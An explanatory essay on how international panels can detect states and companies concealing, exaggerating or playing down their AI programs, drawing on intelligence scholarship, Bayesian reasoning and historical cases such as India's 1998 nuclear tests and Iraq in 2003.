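# Detecting denial and deception about national and corporate AI programs

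## What denial and deception are, and why assessors of AI face them

Denial and deception are the two ways a state or company can keep outsiders from seeing accurately what it has and does. Denial keeps true information from an observer through secrecy, hiding or refusing access. Deception makes an observer believe something false through words, staged evidence or selective truth. Intelligence services have studied both for decades, mostly in connection with armies and weapons, and their methods also apply to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

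Suppose an international scientific panel has to assess how advanced one country's AI is. It has the test scores that the country's leading company published with its latest model, a technical report that omits the size of the training run, two speeches by a minister, customs figures for imported chips, commercial satellite photographs of data centres, and a former employee's recollections. The company produced the first two items and the government the next two, so most of what the panel knows comes from its subject, the state or company under assessment, which may gain or lose by the answer. The photographs show roofs, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the machines inside are computing.

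Real panels are in a similar position. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report. Both bodies synthesise existing research. Neither has spies or the right to enter laboratories, so they rely on what others publish or volunteer.

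### Intent, and what only looks like it

James Bruce spent half of a 24-year intelligence career on denial and deception, much of it at the CIA. In *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, Bruce (2020) defines denial as activity designed to impair the collection of intelligence, and deception as the manipulation of collection, analysis or public opinion through "false, misleading, or even true but tailored information". The inclusion of true information matters a good deal for AI, because a company can try to deceive outsiders with accurate test results. For example, it might run thirty tests and publish only the ten on which its model did best, so that outsiders will think the model is equally strong everywhere.

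Both definitions require intent. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, also requires it, defining deception as deliberate misrepresentation of reality for competitive advantage. In its account, the deceiver has three successive aims: to shape what the target believes, to influence what the target then does, and to benefit from it. A lie that nobody believes is therefore not deception under this definition. In the AI case, the panel might come to believe that a program is two years behind, governments that read the panel's findings might put off an inspection agreement, and the program would gain the time.

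Writers disagree about whether denial is part of deception. Daniel and Herbig put secret-keeping at the core of deception, and Monroe (2012), in *Deception*, also classes denial as deception, as a form of cover. Bruce separates the two, which is more useful to an assessor because the remedies differ. More information helps against denial, but when an assessor is being deceived, more information through the same channel (the route by which it reaches the assessor) can make the problem worse.

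Denial in the strict sense is secrecy that the subject directs at the assessor, or maintains because of what the assessor might conclude. Ordinary secrecy leaves the same gap in the panel's knowledge. AI companies commonly withhold chip counts and training methods, usually to keep them from competitors rather than from scientific panels. Bruce holds that gaps in intelligence on high-priority targets are deliberate. That may be a fair rule for a foreign missile force, but using it to identify denial by AI companies would wrongly implicate most of the industry, because their secrecy so often has a commercial purpose.

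Error and optimism can also look like deception. Two departments may each count the same chips, and the company may publish the inflated total in good faith. A founder may sincerely expect a model to do by spring what it will not do for years. The difference lies in what the speaker knew at the time, which a panel can seldom observe directly.

Deception does not always make a program look stronger. *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), the US Department of the Army's field manual on the subject, states that deception can conceal, amplify or minimise capabilities. Minimising means presenting a program as weaker than it is while admitting that it exists. Bruce describes how Libya, without trying to hide its chemical weapons plant at Rabta, tried to make it look useless by staging a fire, with painted burn marks on the walls, burning tyres for smoke, and ambulances on their way to the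 scene. American intelligence reported the fire as real. In March 1990 an analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception worked out that the plant was intact and still producing.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

The most widely used classification of deception methods comes from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley. Whaley, an American scholar, compiled more than 160 cases of military deception from 1914 onward, and others later used his data to calculate how often deception succeeds. Bell and Whaley divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods under each. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

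| Method | What the deceiver does | How it might look in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Blends the real thing into its background | A state places a training cluster inside a large commercial cloud site, where one more hall attracts no notice |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes the real thing look like something else | A company registers a training centre as a cryptocurrency mine |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Confuses observers about a thing it cannot hide | A laboratory known to be training a large model releases a dozen versions with overlapping names and conflicting specifications |
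| Mimicking (showing) | Copies the features of a real thing | A start-up passes users' questions to a rival's model and presents the answers as its own model's work |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates a false thing outright | A ministry announces a training run that never took place, with charts |
| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention to the wrong place | A government gives visiting scientists a generous tour of a civilian institute while the main work goes on elsewhere |

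Most real deceptions combine hiding and showing. To pass a training centre off as a cryptocurrency mine, a company must hide the features of a training centre and show some features of a mine. The Soviet Union similarly made its wartime command posts, deep underground near Chekhov and Sharapovo outside Moscow, look like research and development facilities from above. Bruce recounts that a US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s only after comparing ten years of satellite images for anomalies and changes. A panel that buys three photographs of a data centre has far fewer images to compare.

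### Confused, or certain and wrong

Bell and Whaley sorted deceptions by method, while Daniel and Herbig sorted them by their effect on the target, a distinction that may matter more to an assessor.

An ambiguity-increasing, or A-type, deception multiplies the possibilities until the target cannot tell which is true. The target then tends to wait for more information or spread its resources thinly. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used Plan Bodyguard to threaten invasions of Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans did not find every threat plausible, but the number of threats helped keep troops in Norway and the Balkans that Hitler needed in France.

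A misleading, or M-type, deception instead removes ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain, and exploited Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would precede any attack. Whaley, quoted by Daniel and Herbig, concluded that the stratagem left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

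In practice the two types overlap. Pure misdirection is rare because prudent commanders prepare for more than one contingency, and a deception meant to mislead often ends up only confusing a target who delays choosing. Daniel and Herbig treat the outcomes as a continuum from confusion to misdirection. They place Fortitude South, the Allied pretence that the main landing would come at Calais, about three-quarters of the way towards misdirection just before D-Day. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after D-Day.

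A panel facing A-type deception will at least know that it is confused, so it can publish a wide range and explain why. M-type deception leaves the panel feeling well informed, so it publishes a narrow range that misses the true value, and nothing in its experience of the work warns it of the error.

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer known for his writing on the psychology of intelligence analysis, used experimental psychology to explain why the M-type is so effective. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) argued that it is far easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change the target's mind. People fit new information into the picture they have, so leaks and contradictory details harm the deceiver less than one would expect. In the Second World War, the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they had turned, to make the others look more reliable,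 but the Germans went on trusting him however blatant his behaviour became. Heuer warned that laboratory results may not transfer neatly to intelligence work, and that it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. For AI, his argument implies that if a panel has already written that a country trails the leaders by a year, the deception most likely to work on it is one that supports that estimate.

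### The four checklists

Heuer came to the problem through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. For a decade from the mid-1960s, the CIA's operations officers quarrelled over whether the KGB had sent him. According to the CIA's memorial article *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, Heuer at first found the thousand-page case against Nosenko persuasive, but the rebuttal later changed his mind. He concluded that each side had written a lawyer's brief, picking the evidence that suited it. In response, he developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst checks every piece of evidence against every plausible explanation and tries to disprove explanations rather than confirm a favourite.

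The four checklists for detecting deception serve a narrower purpose. They direct attention to the circumstances in which deception is likely and to the points at which it might show. Their main questions, put in terms of an AI program, are these:

- Motive, opportunity and means (MOM): What would the subject gain by misleading the assessor? Through which channels could it do so, and has it the skill and resources? What would exposure cost it, and could it tell whether the deception was working?
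- Past opposition practices (POP): Has this subject, or others like it, deceived before? Does the present case fit the pattern, and if not, have circumstances changed enough to explain a departure?
- Manipulability of sources (MOSES): Did the source see the thing itself? How good is its record, and could the subject control it or feed it?
- Evaluation of evidence (EVE): Can the assessor check the whole chain from measurement to publication? Do independent sources agree? Is anything missing that ought to be there?

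The best-supported attribution of the checklists in their present form is to Randolph Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, although writers often credit Heuer. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, a practical guide, says Pherson set them out in his *Handbook of Analytic Tools & Techniques*. Heuer had an earlier role in teaching the subject. He helped design and teach the CIA's first course on deception analysis in 1985, and he and Pherson published a textbook together in 2010. It remains unclear who first drafted the individual questions.

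Pherson's method starts with warning signs that an analyst uses to decide whether the full exercise is worthwhile: a record of deception, high stakes or suspicious timing, a decision that depends on a single piece of information, and some way for the deceiver to see the result. A panel assessing AI will find most of these in almost every case. The stakes are high, the crucial figure often comes from one company, and the panel publishes its conclusions, so the subject can see whether it was believed. Because the signs are so common, they justify going through the checklists but give little reason to suspect anyone in particular.

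### Compute and Bayes' rule

Much of the evidence about AI programs concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's H100 processor counts as 0.5 H100e. Compute is useful to assessors because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to conceal or fake than a claim in a press release. But it is an imperfect guide to capability, because a developer with better methods gets more from the same chips.

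To decide how far such evidence should move a judgement, an assessor can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely an explanation seemed before the evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the alternative is true. Roughly, the checklists on motive and past practice help estimate the prior odds, and those on sources and evidence help estimate the likelihood ratio.

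Suppose a panel thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is playing down its best model, which is odds of 1 to 9. The company then stops publishing the compute behind its models. The panel estimates that a company playing down its work would do this 60 per cent of the time, and an honest one 20 per cent of the time, because honest companies also have trade secrets. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. The panel should be more suspicious than before, but should still think the company is more likely to be honest.

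Next the company assures the panel that it has no stronger model in house. A company with a hidden model is about as likely to say this as a company without one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the panel's estimate stays at 25 per cent. The estimate also stays the same if three newspapers repeat the assurance, because assessors may multiply ratios only where each item adds information that the others do not contain.

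Finally, suppose that playing down on this scale would require a data centre that the company has not reported. The panel commissions a search that would find such a site 30 per cent of the time, and the search finds nothing. The chance of finding nothing is 70 per cent if the site exists and, ignoring false alarms, 100 per cent if it does not. The ratio is 0.7, which lowers the probability of playing down from 25 to about 19 per cent. This calculation illustrates the advice in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter of Heuer's 1999 book, that analysts should not discard a deception hypothesis merely because they lack evidence, since a competent deceiver leaves little.

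The opposite mistake is to treat an empty search as evidence of deception. By the same arithmetic, finding nothing makes deception more likely only if an honest program would have left some trace. James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, was among those convinced that the KGB had sent Nosenko. Bruce attributes the excesses of those years to an exaggerated belief that Soviet deception was everywhere. After Angleton was forced to retire, senior operations officers grew so wary of the subject that in the 1980s they resisted the CIA's attempts to study deception.

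## How often deception works, and how often it is wrongly suspected

The CIA thus went from seeing Soviet deception everywhere to hardly wanting to look for it, and neither attitude was based on a count of cases. The best-known count, in Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), comes from military history. It covers every case Whaley knew of in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968. He found 68 cases in 13 of the 16 wars he examined.

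In Heuer's 1981 summary of the results, deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited something the target already believed. None of the attackers kept perfect security. There was some more or less specific warning every time, but it did not prevent the surprise or deception.

A smaller finding concerns ten cases in which detailed war plans reached the enemy before the attack. In five the plans were real and the attacker had lost them, and in the other five the attacker had planted fakes, such as the false letters British intelligence floated ashore in Spain on a corpse before the invasion of Sicily.

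| | Target believed the plan | Target rejected the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fake | 5 (Gaza 1917, Saint-Mihiel 1918, Alam Halfa 1942, Sicily 1943, Bavaria 1945) | 0 |
| Genuine plan, lost by accident | 1 (German summer offensive in Russia, 1942) | 4 (Warsaw 1920, Belgium 1940, France 1940, Soviet Union 1941) |

The targets were right once in ten.

### How far to trust the figures

The 91 per cent figure is slightly high. In Whaley's main count, which omits one case that he added late, attackers used deception in 56 strategic cases and achieved surprise in 49, or 88 per cent. Elsewhere in the book he also counts two cases about Germany's plan to invade Britain in 1940, where he judged that the deception worked although no invasion followed. Including them gives 51 out of 56, which is probably the source of the 91 per cent.

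How Whaley found his cases matters much more. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalled that only six had come to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception, even faint hints of it, wherever a source reported surprise. A search that starts from surprise will mostly find deceptions that worked. A ruse that the enemy saw through or never noticed may be mentioned in a staff diary but not in the published histories. If twenty such failures are missing, the success rate drops from 51 in 56 to 51 in 76, or 67 per cent.

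Surprise is also an imperfect sign of deception. Eleven of the strategic attacks achieved surprise without deception, so some of the deceived victims would probably have been surprised anyway. Whaley acknowledged that his tables could not prove cause, but one suggests that deception contributed. When the attacker threatened only one place, the defender avoided surprise about the location in 23 of 49 cases. That fell to 4 of 26 when the attacker threatened three or four places, and to none of 7 with five or more.

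The warnings look less damning when false alarms are counted too. False alarms preceded 17 of the 102 strategic and tactical surprises for which Whaley had data, and only 3 of the 61 attacks that surprised nobody. In at least five of the 17 cases, some of the warnings had been correct when given, but the attacker then postponed. Hans Oster, a German officer who passed on the dates of Germany's western offensive, lost credibility this way shortly before his final, accurate warning.

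The ten war plans need similar caution. If the targets had chosen at random which six plans to believe, they would have picked all five fakes only about once in 42 tries, so luck is a poor explanation and selection is a better one. Whaley drew the ten from 114 cases he had chosen because they involved surprise or deception. Cases in which a defender captured a genuine plan, believed it and was waiting for the attack often involved neither, so they were left out. Belgium and France in 1940 may also be one mistake counted twice, since both seem to rest on papers from a German aircraft that came down in Belgium that January. On the other hand, most later histories say that Stalin dismissed the 1942 papers as well, which would leave the targets with none right in ten. Whaley put the finding in a chapter headed "Speculative Conclusions", and it is safest to treat it as proof that capable people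 sometimes dismiss the truth as a plant, not as an estimate of how often they do.

By 1979 Whaley had enlarged his collection to 232 battles in 20 wars, running up to 1973. The larger collection supports the point about existing beliefs. In a later tally of strategic and tactical cases, apparently from the same data, 110 of 131 deceptions (84 per cent) fit what the enemy already believed. It gives weaker support for the success rate, because Whaley assembled it too, and a larger sample does not correct selection bias. In 2007 he wrote that nobody had really tried to replicate the study. He also listed work still to be done, including using the data to find out which methods of detecting deception actually help.

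The 91 per cent is the chance that a deception succeeds once someone attempts it. A panel assessing AI first needs the chance that anyone is attempting one, which cannot be estimated from a collection of cases chosen for surprise or deception. The success rate does affect how much the panel learns from finding nothing. If it would catch only one deception in ten, an empty search lowers a 10 per cent suspicion only to about 9 per cent.

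The figure may not apply to AI in any case. An attacker often needs to fool the enemy for only days or weeks, but a company playing down its best model might have to keep up the pretence for a year, while staff leave and rivals publish.

### Why people miss deception, and why they imagine it

Heuer thought the historical figures agreed with psychologists' laboratory finding that expectations shape perception, most of all when the evidence is vague. Analysts tend to form a view early, when the problem is vaguest, and then receive new information a little at a time. No single item is enough to overturn the view, and nobody considers the items together. An American post-mortem on the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found analysts working this way, hastily comparing each day's reports with those of the day before. Once the view is in writing, the analyst and the organisation both have a stake in it. A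 panel that publishes a report every year has the same problem, though it develops more slowly.

People also fail to notice what is missing. In one experiment that Heuer describes, psychologists gave two groups a diagram of everything that might go wrong with a complex system, but left parts out of one group's version. Even experts in the field overlooked the gaps, which should have been easy to spot, and their judgements suffered. Leaving something out is therefore safer for a deceiver than planting something false. It also helps the deceiver to keep the total amount of evidence small, because people have more confidence in a few items that agree than in a large body of evidence with some contradictions. A panel may be more reassured by three consistent documents from one company than by thirty mixed ones from across the industry, even though the three justify less confidence.

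Heuer reported that people tend to make a yes-or-no decision about a source and then forget their doubts. Someone who accepts a report as 80 per cent reliable then reasons as if it were certain. The error compounds when a conclusion depends on several claims. If three independent claims each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51 per cent.

Evidence still has some influence on people after they learn it is false. Experimenters asked volunteers to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told some that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their actual performance. After the experimenters explained this, the volunteers still believed that they were good or bad at the task, and people who had only watched kept the same beliefs about them. Heuer suggested that once someone has used a piece of evidence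 to build a causal explanation, the explanation still seems plausible after the evidence is discredited. If a company withdraws an inflated test score, readers of the original announcement may therefore continue to think the model is strong.

These habits mostly help the deceiver, but others produce false suspicion. People dislike attributing events to accident or confusion, and they overestimate how far other governments act on a coherent plan. They also attribute other people's behaviour to character and their own to circumstances. Heuer noticed a similar pattern inside the CIA, where specialists on the Soviet Union thought that Moscow was constrained by its circumstances while the Chinese were acting according to their character. The China specialists thought the reverse. Successful deceptions are also easier to remember than the many occasions when nobody tried one.

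Deception is a satisfying explanation for anyone with these habits. It is orderly, makes the analyst who spots it look sophisticated, and confirms what people already think of an adversary. Almost any evidence can also fit it, which is why the quarrel over Nosenko lasted so long. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat came, and the visit led to a peace treaty. Heuer suspected that such mistakes were common but little known because historians rarely study deceptions that never happened.

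### Why more information and more suspicion may not help

Heuer doubted that analysts could counter deception by collecting more information, because experiments had shown that extra information generally makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate. He made an exception for highly diagnostic information, whose likelihood ratio is far from 1. An inspector's count of the chips in a building could qualify, but a fourth interview with the company's chief executive almost certainly would not.

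Being more suspicious, the other obvious remedy, can help an analyst who has never considered deception. Beyond that, Heuer argued, suspicion makes analysts doubt all the evidence, which leaves them only their preconceptions to go on. Worse, they will usually dismiss as deceptive the evidence that doesn't fit those preconceptions, and when the deception plays to existing beliefs, that is the true evidence. A deceiver can also exploit alertness, as a magician does by directing where a watchful audience looks.

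Experience with deception offers little protection either. Whaley rated the British as the masters of deception in the Second World War, yet they fell for a fairly crude German ruse. From September 1940, Hitler's forces kept pretending that an invasion of Britain was still coming. By Whaley's estimate, this kept some 25 British divisions at home for about 18 months.

Heuer also discussed a study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, by the political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi. In each case, leaders had discounted specific signs of the attack because they clashed with broad assumptions about what the enemy would do. Ben-Zvi concluded that analysts should give such signs more weight. Heuer thought this might well be good advice but pointed out that Ben-Zvi had not looked at cases where analysts were right to discount alarming signs. Giving them more weight every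 time would produce more false alarms, which also do harm. The same objection applies to Whaley's collection.

Heuer recommended better handling of existing evidence. He said analysts should compare competing hypotheses, some with deception and some without, and list what they would expect to see if each were true. To break fixed ideas, he suggested competing teams, brainstorming across disciplines, and a devil's advocate to argue for deception. If the question was too large for one analyst, he thought a small staff might represent the deception view, provided it did not become an elite or a ritual opposition. He hoped only for incremental gains, and he had no trial results to show that these measures worked. They require few resources, though, and a panel without spies could adopt nearly all of them.

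### India, 1998: the preparations that nobody reported

India tested three nuclear devices underground at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. American intelligence had given no warning, and officials in Washington learned of the first tests from the Indian government's announcement.

Late in 1995, less than three years before India's 1998 nuclear tests, American satellites photographed preparations for a test at the same site. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called the test off. This intelligence success also taught the Indians what had given them away. According to later Indian accounts, the engineers in 1998 did much of their work at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place before morning, so that successive photographs would look alike. Scientists visited the site in army uniform.

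India combined this denial with deception. In the weeks before the tests, senior officials led American diplomats to believe that no test was imminent and that the new government would first review defence policy.

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which came to power in March 1998, had said in its election manifesto that it would exercise the option to introduce nuclear weapons. Admiral David Jeremiah, a retired vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the failure for the director of central intelligence and summarised his findings publicly on 2 June. He granted that the preparations had been hard to detect, but he also found that intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the BJP would behave as Americans would in its place. On that assumption, the manifesto was campaign talk, and no sensible government would invite economic sanctions by testing. Jeremiah wanted analysts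 to examine such assumptions more rigorously and to bring in outside experts when a country was going through a major political change. He also criticised how the agencies directed their collection and how much of what they collected went unexamined.

India's concealment was much more effective because analysts assumed it would not conduct a nuclear test. They found the unchanged satellite photographs reassuring. If they had expected a test, they could have treated the photographs as uninformative, because India knew what the satellites could see.

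### Iraq, 2003: evasion read as proof

In October 2002 an American national intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Search teams later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

A presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, reported in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It criticised analysts for in effect reversing the burden of proof. They looked for evidence that Iraq had no weapons and, when they did not find it, assumed the weapons existed. They also tended to attribute gaps in the evidence to Iraqi concealment. The commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq,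 which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to United Nations inspectors in the 1990s.

In one of the commission's examples, analysts saw in satellite images what looked like growing activity at suspected Iraqi chemical weapons sites, including tanker trucks of a type they associated with such weapons. The analysts had not realised that part of the apparent growth came from the United States photographing the sites more often.

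The CIA's own review, *Misreading Intentions* (2006), re-examined the same years from the Iraqi side. In 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. When the inspections were more intrusive than it expected, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden and kept poor records of the destruction. It later admitted some of this but could not prove it. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Afraid of what he would reveal, the Iraqi government handed over a mass of documents and made new admissions. It was now largely telling the truth, but outsiders took the admissions as proof that Iraq had lied successfully for four years and was presumably still lying.

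The review acknowledges that Iraq kept obstructing inspectors and concealing things. It concludes that analysts detected real deceptions but misread the reasons for them. They focused on the weapons, which were Washington's concern, and thought too little about what a frightened dictatorship would want to protect, such as its leader's safety, its secrets and its standing.

By early 2003, even Iraqi attempts to comply could look like concealment. That February, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the UN Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell presented this as concealment. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who later studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, concluded that the officers were trying to obey an order to remove every trace of the old weapons programmes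 before inspectors arrived.

Analysts treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as strong evidence of hidden weapons because they compared Iraq with an innocent state that had nothing else to hide. Suppose a regime with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time, and a regime without weapons, but with palaces, bodyguards and a reputation to protect, might do so 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so obstruction should hardly have changed their estimate of whether Iraq had hidden weapons.

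### The same two errors in an assessment of AI

Suppose that a panel's last report put a country about a year behind the leaders in AI. The country's main company then releases a model and a technical report that fit the estimate, and the ministry's chip figures fit it too. In fact the company has a much stronger model in house and is using it to speed up its research. A former employee mentions a computing cluster that appears in none of the documents. The panel finds nothing to support the remark and sets it aside because everything else fits the estimate. It has also dismissed a promise by the country's leaders to take the lead within two years as political talk. Its next report repeats the estimate with a narrower range, based on three new documents that all came from the country it was assessing.

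Now suppose the company is honest. It stops publishing the compute behind its models, declines a visit to a data centre, and twice postpones a release. Then it raises its published chip count, because two departments had been using different definitions. All of this is consistent with a hidden program, but also with trade secrecy, a bookkeeping error and delay. Delays are common in any large undertaking; Whaley found that about 44 per cent of the military operations he studied started late. An already suspicious panel might treat the corrected chip count as proof of earlier lies, as American analysts treated Iraq's admissions in 1995. Other companies would then have a reason to leave their own mistakes uncorrected. A rival government that believed in the hidden program might cut short its safety testing to catch up.

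The panel is more likely to find out that it missed a deception than that it wrongly suspected an honest company. A hidden model may come to light when the company releases it or when its effects become too large to explain away. But nothing an honest company releases can show that it never had something better. In Iraq, it took an invasion and more than a year of searching to establish that the suspected weapons were not there. A panel that learns only from the errors it discovers will learn mostly from missed deceptions, and is likely to become more suspicious than the evidence warrants.

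## Ask who gains by hiding, exaggerating or playing down

A panel can reduce both errors by working out what the subject stands to gain before it looks closely at the evidence. It first lists the audiences that matter to the subject, such as rivals, regulators, investors, customers and treaty partners. For each one, it asks what the subject would gain if that audience overestimated the program, underestimated it or did not know about it, and what the subject would lose if the audience found out. The panel can then judge in which direction a given statement is likely to be wrong, if it is wrong. A pitch to investors will tend to overstate the program, and a filing with a regulator will tend to understate it.

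The table lists common motives. Few subjects will have all of them.

| Subject | Audience | Hiding | Exaggerating | Playing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Rival states | Prevents copying or sabotage | Deters pressure, or makes rivals overspend | Avoids provoking a faster rival program |
| State | Treaty partners | Protects work that an agreement forbids | Strengthens its hand before signing | Keeps it under an agreed limit |
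| State | Investors and foreign customers | Conceals dependence on imported chips | Attracts capital and export orders | Little to gain |
| Company | Rival companies | Protects methods | Discourages competitors and attracts staff | Keeps rivals from hurrying |
| Company | Regulators | Avoids inspection | Earns a say in writing the rules | Keeps a model below a legal threshold |
| Company | Investors | Conceals a failed training run | Raises the company's valuation | Makes the next result look better |
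| Company | Customers | Conceals faults | Wins sales | Calms fears about a powerful model |

One subject can have reasons to exaggerate and to play down at the same time. Suppose a company is raising money while its parliament debates a licence for the most capable models. It tells investors that its new model is months ahead of the competition, and tells the parliamentary committee that the model is a modest improvement on the last one. Both statements may be defensible, because the company can pick different tests to support each. A panel that reads both can at least see the range of the company's claims. A difference only in emphasis is probably ordinary salesmanship, but a conflict over something checkable, such as the number of chips in use, is an incongruity, a detail that does not fit the picture presented.

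A single statement can help a company with two audiences. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models that September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. A regulator may take this as a sign of caution, and an investor as a sign that the models are very strong. Neither reading is a reason to think the statement is false.

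People within states and companies also have their own motives. A provincial official may exaggerate the figures for a computing project to impress the national government, which may then repeat them in good faith.

### When it pays to reveal a secret

Military planners keep some capabilities secret so that opponents can't counter them, but a capability can't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines how states handle this trade-off in long peacetime competitions. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little incentive to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could duplicate it after losing it, and when it doubts that the opponent could find an effective countermeasure.

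In commercial AI, rivals usually counter an advance by copying it. On Green and Long's reasoning, a company should therefore publish test scores, which help rivals little with copying, and withhold its training methods, which would help them a great deal. Many companies do this. A company also loses less by showing its current model when a better one is nearly ready, so a public release is a poor guide to the best model it has.

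Governments may also reveal things to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing some military capabilities so that competitors spend money countering something they only partly understand. A government could do this using only true information, for example by publicising a real but minor AI project that would be expensive to defend against.

OpenAI's estimate of its lead shows how a claim can be self-serving and still roughly right. At a conference in June 2025, Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with national security officials, said OpenAI had told senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of the competition (The Washington Times, 2025). This was before it released its first reasoning model, a type trained to work through problems step by step. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up five months later. OpenAI had an obvious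 reason to exaggerate its lead to the government, but an official who discounted the estimate for that reason would have ended up with a less accurate one. Mulligan said the surprise was that the first company to catch up was Chinese. Her account also deserves some caution, because it is a company's recollection of its own forecast.

### Why a weak program may prefer doubt

A state may refuse inspection because it has less than others fear. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) presents a mathematical model of a large, well-armed power facing a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons. The small state decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which might fail. It then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes, and the large power decides whether to attack. Some leaders of the large power would attack whatever the inspectors found,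 and some never would. The rest are opportunists, who would attack a state they knew to be unarmed but leave alone an armed one whose leader they considered responsible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the large power would attack 70 per cent of the time if it knew the small state was unarmed, 10 per cent if it knew the state was armed and believed it had a responsible leader, and 30 per cent if it was unsure whether the state was armed. An unarmed state can then reduce its risk from 70 to 30 per cent by keeping inspectors out. It also has less reason to build weapons. Arming would lower the risk of attack by 60 percentage points if inspectors could confirm it, but without inspections the large power cannot tell whether the state is armed, so weapons would be useful only if an attack came. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that ambiguity can substitute for weapons, and that both countries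 are sometimes better off without inspections.

On these numbers an armed state should welcome inspectors. But the large power also worries that the small state's leader may be reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, which inspectors can't measure. If the large power would see an open display of weapons as a sign of recklessness, the display could provoke the attack the weapons were meant to deter. Armed and unarmed states may then both refuse inspection, so a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and an assessor would learn nothing from it. The same model has another stable outcome in which every state discloses, and there a refusal would be unusual. An assessor therefore needs to know what comparable states and companies normally do before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

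For an AI program, the "attack" might be tighter export controls or pressure in a negotiation. A government whose program lags could practise denial by refusing to discuss it and letting others imagine something better. If it also leaked hints of a secret laboratory that did not exist, that would be deception. In the model, doubt makes some opportunists hold back, but this strategy could easily backfire with AI, because a rival that suspects a secret program may speed up its own or cut off chip supplies. A panel should not assume that every government with a weak program has a motive to make it look stronger.

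### Why openness can be dangerous

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money and inspections could reassure each that the other was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

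An agreement with inspections thus has to give inspectors enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. For example, access might be measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If inspectors need at least 60 to catch cheating, and the inspected state becomes vulnerable above 40, no level is acceptable to both sides. But if the state can move its other secrets elsewhere and be safe up to 80, any level from 60 to 80 will work.

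Coe and Vaynman found this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms agreement would have required because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors for a similar reason to Britain's, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. These cases show that honest or weak states sometimes have strong reasons to refuse access, but not how often such reasons explain a refusal.

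The problem is worse when military and civilian equipment look alike, because inspectors have to look more closely. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that disclosure is riskier when a technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, since proof of compliance can expose other information. Both difficulties apply to AI. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a military planning system, and an inspector who wants to know which may have to examine the software that a rival would most like to steal. A company will be even warier if the panel's members come from rival countries.

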